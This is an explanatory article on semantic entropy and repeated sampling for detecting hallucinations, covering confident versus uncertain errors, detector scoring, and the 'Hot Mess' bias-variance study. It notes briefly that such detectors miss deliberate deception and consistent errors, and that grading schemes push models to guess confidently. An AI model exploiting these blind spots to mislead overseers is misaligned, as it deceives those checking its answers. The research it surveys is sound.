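# Using sampling variance to distinguish confident from uncertain errors in language models

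## Repeated sampling and the two kinds of wrong answer

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and researchers use the differences as evidence about errors. A wrong answer that appears in all or nearly all of the samples is a confident error. A wrong answer to a question on which the samples disagree is an uncertain error. "Confident" here describes only the pattern of answers, which a model can produce without anything like a feeling of certainty.

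The best-known method built on this idea is semantic entropy, which scores how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a high score often goes with a wrong answer. Farquhar described the method's limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

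### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, pieces of text often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

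Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens those probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the software picks the most probable token more often, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. Always picking that token produces the greedy answer.

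The greedy answer is not always the most probable one. Suppose the first token of a year is "19" with probability 0.6 and "18" with probability 0.4. Three endings are equally likely after "19", while only "98" can follow "18". Greedy decoding starts with "19" and produces a year with probability 0.2, although 1898 has probability 0.4.

Temperature zero should make every run identical, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 distinct texts from 1,000 temperature-zero runs of the open model Qwen3-235B on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the texts shared their first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The runs differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly alters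 the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. With code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 runs matched. Both birthplaces are correct, so different texts don't always mean different answers.

Users of recent commercial models often can't choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default (Anthropic's migration guide, 2026), and requests to GPT-6 Astra must omit the setting (OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, 2026). Users can still ask these models the same question ten times and count the answers, but only at the provider's setting and without a greedy answer for comparison.

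### The answer distribution and the four cases

Repeated samples are drawn from a model's answer distribution, which is the probability it gives each possible answer to one question under fixed sampling settings. Suppose two models are asked when the first Tour de France took place. The right answer is 1903, but both models have 1904 as their greedy answer. Over ten samples, the first model answers 1904 every time. The second answers 1904 three times, 1898, 1901 and 1905 twice each, and 1910 once. An ordinary accuracy test would simply mark both models wrong. A simple measure of the difference between them is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 100 percent for the first model and 30 percent for the second.

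Uncertain errors are easy to produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the open model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. Varying answers can also include the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Asking again can therefore correct the sotorasib answer, but it did not correct the letter count.

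Right answers can agree or scatter too, which makes four cases. The table attaches invented counts for 100 questions.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 60 | 12 (confident errors) |
| Samples scatter | 10 | 18 (uncertain errors) |

If a model always repeated its right answers and varied its wrong ones, repeated sampling would reveal every factual error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues began from roughly this hypothesis in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1 and measured how much the answers varied. On trivia questions, their 52-billion-parameter model's answers varied less when its greedy answer was right. On programming problems, the signal got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The team concluded that the measure was not a robust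 sign of whether a model knows an answer.

The line between confident and uncertain errors is partly a choice. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict rule, under which an error is "self-consistent" only if all 15 samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, mean the same as the wrong greedy answer. A single sample with a different meaning puts the error in the other class. Temperature matters a good deal under a rule like this. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and at temperature 1 the wrong one has probability 0.8 and the right one 0.2. Ten samples at that temperature will all be wrong about one time in nine. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and ten wrong samples out of ten become slightly more likely than not. The same model's error on the same question will therefore usually count as uncertain at temperature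 1, but will count as confident about half the time at temperature 0.5.

### With an answer key and without one

What we can learn from the spread of a model's answers depends heavily on whether we have an answer key. Evaluations have one, but people who use a model to find something out usually don't.

An answer key shows which answers are wrong, so diagnosis only requires using spread to sort the 30 wrong answers in the table into 12 confident and 18 uncertain ones. Too few samples or a badly chosen threshold can put borderline errors in the wrong group, but neither group can include a right answer.

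Without the answer key, the spread of the samples can only split the 100 answers into 72 on which the samples agree and 28 on which they scatter. The 72 consist of 60 right answers and 12 confident errors, and sampling can't separate the two. The 28 include 10 right answers that look like errors. Finding errors without the key is detection, which is harder than diagnosis, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Tan and colleagues did both. They used the reference answers to find the errors and repeated sampling to sort them, then tested how well various detectors could pick out each kind of error without the references.

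### Three things called confidence

A detector needs a score, and three different scores are usually called "confidence." One is agreement between samples, which is measured across many answers to the same question.

Token probability is calculated from a single answer, as the product or an average of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Kadavath and colleagues found that on trivia questions, the tokens of correct greedy answers tended to have higher probabilities than those of wrong ones. But token probability also depends on wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" divide the probability between them, so each can be improbable even when every sample names the same city. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not return them to developers.

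The third is stated confidence, such as "I am 90 percent sure". A model generates these words token by token, like the rest of the answer, and they can be completely at odds with how much its samples vary. The birthday prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to respond only if it knew the date, but it gave three different dates in three samples. Kalai and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and training aimed at high scores favours guessing. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "sometime in autumn". An uncertain error can therefore read just as firmly as a confident one in a single reply, and telling them apart requires more samples.

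P(True) is a hybrid measure that appears often in the research. Researchers show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "True". This is a token probability for the true-or-false question rather than the original one.

### Scoring a detector

The standard measure for any of these scores is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Kadavath and colleagues note, it does not measure calibration, that is, whether answers with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

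The counts in the table are enough to calculate an AUROC. The score has two values, "scatters" and "agrees", with "scatters" the more suspect. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. In 1,080 pairs the wrong answer scatters and the right one agrees, so the score ranks them correctly. In 120 pairs the reverse happens. The remaining 900 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,080 + 450) / 2,100, or about 0.73, which looks like a moderately useful detector.

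When the AUROC is calculated separately for each kind of error against the 70 right answers, it is 0.93 for the 18 uncertain errors and 0.43, worse than chance, for the 12 confident ones. A confident error can at best tie with a right answer, and it scores as more reliable than any right answer whose samples disagree. Measured results show the same pattern. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. A single AUROC for all errors therefore depends on how many of each kind the test contains.

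AUROC is a poor measure of what a user would gain. For that, researchers use selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its score is good enough and otherwise declines or passes the question on. Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy on the questions the system still answers, which they call rejection accuracy. In the invented example, a system that responds only when the samples agree answers 72 questions and gets 60 right, so accuracy rises from 70 to 83 percent. It also declines 28 questions, 10 of which it would have got right. A stricter threshold can't improve accuracy further, because all 72 answers, including the 12 wrong ones, have the same score.

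Much the same arithmetic applies to human review. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a "safety gate in clinical workflows", because an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. This is true on average. In the table, 83 percent of the agreeing answers are right, against 36 percent of the scattered ones. If a clinician checks every scattered answer and corrects every mistake found there, the number of errors falls from 30 to 12. The remaining 12 are all confident errors, which nobody checked because the samples agreed. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain-language post from the Oxford group behind the method, lists what the method can miss: facts or habits of reasoning that the model learned wrongly in training, training that does not fit the setting,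 and deliberate deception. For instance, a drug dose learned from an outdated source could come back the same in every sample.

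## Measuring how much sampled answers vary

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, giving one answer six times, a second three times and a third once. The answer shares are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Researchers usually summarize the spread of such shares as a single number in one of three ways.

Agreement is the largest share, here 0.6.

The chance that two random draws give different answers is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, because squaring an answer's share gives the probability that both draws produce it. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two draws match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 and differ with probability 0.54.

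Entropy multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the products and reverses the sign:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when all the samples agree. For ten samples, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ.

Agreement depends only on the share of samples that give the leading answer. If the four minority samples had given four different answers, agreement would still be 0.6, but the chance that two samples differ would rise to 0.60 and entropy to 1.23. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) preferred entropy for this reason in *When Models Hesitate*. The choice of measure hardly matters for confident errors, since a unanimous set of answers has the lowest possible spread on every measure.

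### Semantic entropy step by step

All three formulas need a rule for which answers count as the same. A short program can apply such a rule to numbers or multiple-choice letters. Arana and colleagues' program, for example, treats 26 and 26.00 as one answer. Free text is harder to match. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France that produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged. Semantic entropy is the entropy after answers with the same meaning are merged, and calculating it takes four steps.

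1. **Sample.** Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. They drew one more at temperature 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, and this was the one they marked right or wrong.

2. **Test for entailment.** One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers mean the same if each entails the other. One direction is not enough, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but the reverse fails. The test includes the question, since "Paris" on its own states nothing. A separate model does the judging. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to recognise entailment, while the 2024 team settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgements matched those of human raters well.

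3. **Group.** The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing group, and either adds it to a group that matches or starts a new one.

4. **Compute entropy over the groups.** A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues averaged the log-probability per token, then rescaled the group totals to add up to one. Where a provider hides token probabilities, a "discrete" version uses each group's share of the samples. If the ten answers above form groups of six, three and one, discrete semantic entropy is 0.90.

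Sampled paragraphs are harder to compare than short answers, because a model asked to rewrite a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

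### How the method developed

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues estimated entropy over exact token sequences. They averaged the negative log-probability of 200 sampled answers per question, so a model with many ways to phrase one right answer got a high entropy estimate.

Two other methods from this period also compare samples. In self-consistency voting, which Arana and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues (2023), a model works through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. Voting uses agreement to improve accuracy, but it produces no warning and can't correct an error that most of the samples share. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), does produce a warning. It draws one response to check and several more for comparison, then tests each sentence of the first response against each of the other responses, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025)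 describe it in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

Kuhn and colleagues added the grouping step in 2023. They tested it on four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per question. With the largest model, the sampled answers to a trivia question had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model answered wrongly, and 1.89 when it answered correctly. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions. Counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79, so most of the signal on trivia was available without an entropy formula. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage: semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting reached 0.66.

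The 2023 formula gave every group equal weight, so a rare answer counted as much as a common one. The 2024 study instead weighted each group by its probability. On the 6–3–1 split, the 2023 formula would give 1.34 nats and the 2024 formula 0.90. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that the new formula gave much better results, and that bugs in the earlier code had made the 2023 scores worse than they should have been.

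The main experiment in 2024 tested each of six open models on five question sets. The models came from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions each. Some sets come with background passages, which the team withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Entropy without grouping averaged 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states 0.687. These figures cover all wrong answers, including the repeated ones that semantic entropy can't flag.

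Grouping by meaning matters less when answers are short and structured. Arana and colleagues took five samples at temperature 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 130 maths, multiple-choice and format-following prompts. Plain entropy over the final answers had an AUROC of 0.80 for Sonnet and 0.64 for GPT-4o, and semantic entropy did no better. This was almost guaranteed, because their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format. The experiment supports using plain entropy on structured answers but provides no evidence about free text.

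### What a few samples can establish

Ten samples give only a rough picture of the answer distribution. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, that answer will appear in all ten samples about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰) and in exactly nine about 27 percent of the time. So the same model's error on the same question can look confident in one set of ten samples and uncertain in the next.

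The same calculation can also give a lower bound on an answer's probability when all the samples agree. An answer with a probability of 0.74 has a 5 percent chance of filling all ten samples, so ten identical samples put the 95 percent lower bound at only 0.74. A model that gives some other answer a quarter of the time could still produce ten identical samples. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

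| Identical samples | Chance of this if the true probability is 0.8 | Chance if it is 0.9 | 95% lower bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 0.74 |
| 15 | 4% | 21% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.90 |
| 59 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.95 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives an answer at least 95 percent of the time, we need 59 samples, all with that answer. Most studies use between five and fifteen, so their "confident errors" include some answers that the model would fairly often replace with another if sampled again. How many depends on how common such borderline questions are in the test, which we can't calculate from the 59-sample bound because it applies to one question at a time.

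Small samples also make spread look smaller than it is. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten answers in the opening example, 27 contain two different answers, a proportion of 0.60. The formula gives 0.54 because it also counts each sample paired with itself. Entropy has a similar bias, since answers that don't appear in the sample add nothing to the total.

### Getting more out of each sample

McCabe and colleagues correct the bias in entropy with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings a model could produce in answer to a question, including those not yet seen. An answer that appears only once suggests that others are missing. In the 6–3–1 example, one of the ten samples is such a singleton, so the standard Good–Turing estimate is that the sample has covered 90 percent of the meanings. Three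 observed meanings then imply about 3.3 in all. The correction reduces each answer's share by a tenth to allow for the missing answers, and gives extra weight to rare answers because ten samples would often miss them. This raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06.

The team's "hybrid" version normally uses the larger of the Good–Turing figure and an estimate based on how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. They tested it on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, treating the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the correction reduced the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.78 to 0.50 on general-knowledge questions and from 1.68 to 0.80 on biomedical ones. It had the lowest error for every model and question set. The estimated number of meanings, used alone, was also among the best methods they compared for flagging wrong answers.

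This correction does little for unanimous answers. Ten identical samples include no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the model's answers have only one meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) adds information from token probabilities, using the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct wordings of it already sampled, combined. If the model writes "1904" and the token probabilities multiply to 0.95, that single sample shows that 1904 has a probability of at least 0.95. Establishing this by counting would take 59 identical samples.

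Their method starts from a range of possible answer distributions, with a prior, learned from 200 training questions, for the number of meanings. Each new sample narrows the range. The method estimates semantic entropy and how uncertain that estimate is, and it keeps sampling until the uncertainty is low enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. On average, it needed 59 percent as many samples as the 2024 approach to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is greatest with very few samples. For Llama 2 7B on trivia, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.67 for discrete semantic entropy, and five gave 0.76 against 0.73. For the larger Mistral Small 24B, five samples gave 0.69 with either method.

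In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) replaced random sampling with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This produces a list of different answers with their probabilities, whereas random sampling often repeats answers. When the small open model Gemma 3 4B answered trivia questions in two to four tokens, 30 to 50 percent of the ten samples were duplicates. The team weighted each beam answer by its probability and measured how far the list differed in meaning from the greedy answer.

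Ten beam answers provably give a smaller expected error than ten random samples whenever the beam answers together hold more than about 84 percent of the model's probability. Only 23 percent of the trivia questions met that condition, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and beam search often did better even when the condition wasn't met. Each method's score measures how well it chose which answers to withhold, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over six question sets, beam search raised the score from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B. In a test on two of the question sets, the advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens.

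Bayesian estimation and beam search both need token probabilities, which some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not return. Without them, we can draw more samples or correct the entropy for answers the samples missed, but the bounds in the table still apply when all the samples agree.

### How the settings change the verdict

Temperature has the most direct effect on how much sampled answers vary. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes how every token becomes equally likely as temperature rises without limit, the opposite extreme from the greedy answer. We could therefore make almost any error look confident or uncertain by choosing the temperature.

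Temperature affects the amount of spread much more than it affects how well spread ranks answers. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that, for the small open model Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 at temperature 0.6, 0.83 at 0.8 and 0.82 at 1.0. Raising the temperature increases the spread of both right and wrong answers, so their order can stay much the same. However, Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for OPT. Below that the samples had too little variety, and above it they became less accurate.

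With a fixed threshold between confident and uncertain errors, the number of errors classed as confident can change with the sampling temperature. *HACK* (2025), a study of wrong answers that models give with certainty, used semantic entropy to identify these answers and found more of them in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at 1. A statement such as "30 percent of this model's errors are confident" therefore means little without the temperature, even if a detector based on the same samples works equally well at both temperatures.

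*Learned Hallucination Detection* notes that some software returns token probabilities from before the temperature adjustment. These probabilities describe the model at temperature 1, but the samples they accompany may come from a much narrower distribution.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.9. Suppose a question has two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Without the cut-off, ten samples would all agree 43 percent of the time. With it, the software always discards the second answer, so every sample agrees no matter how many we draw. The lower bounds in the table then apply to the truncated distribution, not to the model's own probabilities.

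The number of samples matters most when a rule requires all of them to agree. An answer with probability 0.9 meets that requirement 59 percent of the time with five samples and 21 percent with fifteen, so a study with fewer samples will tend to report more confident errors from the same model. A small number of samples works well enough for ranking answers by risk. Farquhar and colleagues write in their post that about five is plenty, and estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

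Wrongly putting matching answers in separate groups can make a confident error look uncertain, and wrongly grouping different answers together can make an uncertain error look confident. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which LLaMA 2 Chat 70B dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups, so a correct and consistent answer looked uncertain. In another case, it merged "brain" and "central nervous system" in answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames, where the difference matters.

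Mistakes in judging whether two answers share a meaning add up over a set of samples. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment test against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it 92.7 percent accurate on trivia. Ten answers that share a meaning need nine correct comparisons to end up in one group. If all ten were worded differently and each comparison independently had a 92.7 percent chance of being correct, all nine would be correct only about half the time. Real samples often repeat each other word for word, which makes false splits rarer, but for sentence-length answers, reading some of the groups is a worthwhile check before relying on the counts.

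Some researchers group answers by similarity score instead of entailment, which requires choosing a threshold. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were close enough. The threshold that worked best on validation data ranged from 0.80 for one question set to 0.95 for others. On financial summaries by GPT-5.4, with a threshold of 0.90, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. A measure that used the similarity scores directly, without sorting answers into groups, reached 0.75 on the same samples. The summaries evidently varied in ways related to errors, but the differences were too small for the threshold to separate them into groups. On a set of finance and law questions, using the scores directly raised AUROC only from 0.51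 to 0.54.

Users can't choose the temperature for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't repeat an experiment at 0.5 or raise the temperature to see whether samples that all agreed begin to differ. Drawing more samples partly makes up for this, because an alternative answer with a probability of 0.05 will probably be missing from ten samples but has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 59.

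Finally, every calculation here assumes that the samples are independent. In a chat product with memory turned on, an answer from one conversation can become part of the prompt for the next, and the model may repeat it. Asking again within the same conversation has the same problem. Ten matching answers may then provide little more evidence than one, so each sample needs a new conversation with memory turned off. Web search can make the answers vary less or more, since the samples may all draw on the same page or on different ones.

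## Splitting error into a systematic and a random part

Agreement, entropy and the chance that two samples differ do not depend on which answer is correct. They have the same value for a model that dates the first Tour de France to 1903 in nine samples out of ten and for one that dates it to 1904 equally often, although the correct year is 1903. When an answer key is available, a standard result from statistics splits a model's error on a question into bias, which depends on how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance, which depends on how much the answers scatter around their average.

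Researchers have used variance's share of total error to study whether larger models fail more consistently than smaller ones. This share is easy to misread because it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent.

### The derivation for one question

Suppose a question has four options and the first is correct. We represent the correct answer as the list y = (1, 0, 0, 0) and each sampled answer as a list x, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error of a sample is the squared distance between x and y. This is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, because a wrong answer's list differs from y by 1 in two places.

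Let p be the average of x over many samples, which is simply the model's answer distribution. The gap between a sample and the truth then has two parts:

x − y = (x − p) + (p − y)

Squaring this gives the squared length of each part plus a cross term, 2(x − p)·(p − y). Since p is the average of the samples, x − p averages to zero, and so does the cross term. That leaves

average of |x − y|² = |p − y|² + average of |x − p|²

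The left side is the expected error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which most writers shorten to "bias", and the second is the variance.

For sampled answers, the total error is twice the probability of a wrong answer. The variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer, which is the chance that two random draws differ. The variance therefore adds nothing to a measure of spread, and of the two parts, the answer key affects only the bias.

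Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The bias is (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.62, and the variance is 1 − (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.18. If the model instead gives each of the four options probability 0.25, the bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the variance is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. The table adds a third case, in which the model is right with probability 0.9.

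| Probability of each option (right answer first) | Bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Pure guessing has a variance share of only one half, because the average of many guesses is still far from the truth. The first and last rows have the same variance, but their shares are 0.10 and 0.90. When a model chooses between two answers, one of them right, its variance share equals its probability of being right.

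### Resampling instead of retraining

In the textbook version of this decomposition, variance measures how much a model's prediction changes across retrainings with fresh data or different random starts. Repeated sampling keeps the trained model fixed, so its variance comes only from differences between runs.

The two versions can classify the same error differently. Suppose a model learned the date 1904 from a single bad web page and now gives it every time. The error counts as pure bias under resampling. But copies retrained without that page might give many different dates, so the error would count as mostly variance under the textbook method.

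Both versions also treat the answer key as correct. If the key is wrong and the model always gives the correct answer, the calculated bias is the largest possible.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used resampling to study why models often fail to recall a fact in one language that they know in another. If a model could not access the fact in the second language, its answers there would centre on a different answer from the one it gives in the first, and averaging more of them would not help. If it were merely less sure, its answers would scatter around the one it gives in the first language. They drew ten answers per question from two Gemini 2.5 models, two GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-R1. After averaging the answers, they estimated that 90 to 95 percent of the examples fitted the second explanation. They defined bias as distance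 from the model's answer in the first language, so an error the model makes in both languages would not count.

The same study shows why lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove variance. Asked what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established (1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average answer of 1991.7 at the default temperature, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero it answered 1986 every time. If 8.4 is the standard deviation, the expected squared error at the default temperature is 0.3² + 8.4², or about 70.7, nearly all of it variance. At temperature zero it is 6² = 36, all of it bias. Lowering the temperature roughly halved the squared error but turned an uncertain error into a confident one. Averaging ten answers at the default temperature would divide the variance by ten and leave the bias unchanged, for an expected squared error of about 7.1.

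### The Hot Mess experiments

The best-known use of the decomposition on language models grew out of an argument about AI risk. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal assume that it will behave consistently, whereas humans are intelligent but often "a hot mess". In a small survey, one group of subjects ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

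In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a measure called error-incoherence, which is the variance summed over a set of questions divided by the total error summed over the same questions. A value of 0 means the model repeats every error it makes. A value of 1 means its average answer is right on every question, and all the error comes from individual answers that differ from that average. They compare bias-dominated errors to pursuing a wrong goal and variance-dominated errors to industrial accidents.

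They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, commercial reasoning models from 2025, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). The models also attempted 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, graded by unit tests, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

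The team drew at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they generally divided these among ten sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs for each set. The variance they measured therefore comes from both the choice of examples and the randomness of sampling. They found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole question set, but not necessarily for individual questions.

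The clearest result is that, in every setting, variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Because models also reason longer on harder questions, the researchers tried to separate length from difficulty by splitting the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Software repairs with more actions showed a similar pattern. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model but Sonnet 4.

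*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of the options than a short one, which may support only one or two. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

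The results for model size were mixed. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, the variance share fell on the easy groups. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy, because bias fell faster than variance did. Among other open model families, the variance share on the hardest questions rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

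Two further experiments were more controlled. In the first, the team trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimisation program that moves step by step towards a function's minimum. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In the second, the team averaged o4-mini's probability estimates on GPQA over groups of up to 32 samples. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as the theory predicts.

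Critics first objected to the name "incoherence". In February 2026, RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always produces the same output would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that coherence had stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the paper's experiments.

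One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. Another defended the measure, arguing that it describes what failures look like when they happen, not how often they happen. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues now report an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence.

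### The October re-measurement

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues raised a more technical challenge in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They ran the Hot Mess code on invented sets of nine answers. A model that answers correctly eight times in nine on every question scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125.

The scores are this extreme because the paper's main results use log-loss instead of squared error. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gives to the right answer. A sampled letter puts all the probability on one answer, so a wrong letter gives the right answer a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. To avoid this, the code replaces each zero with about 10⁻¹². The loss is then almost zero for a right sample and 27.6 for a wrong one.

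The log-loss version also requires averaging the logarithms of the probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, then converting the result back into probabilities that add up to one. With eight right samples and one wrong one, the average logarithm is −27.6/9, or about −3.1, for the right answer and −8 × 27.6/9, or about −24.6, for the wrong one. The difference of 21.5 corresponds to odds of roughly two billion to one. The average therefore puts nearly all the probability on the right answer, so bias is close to zero and the code counts the entire error of 3.1 as variance.

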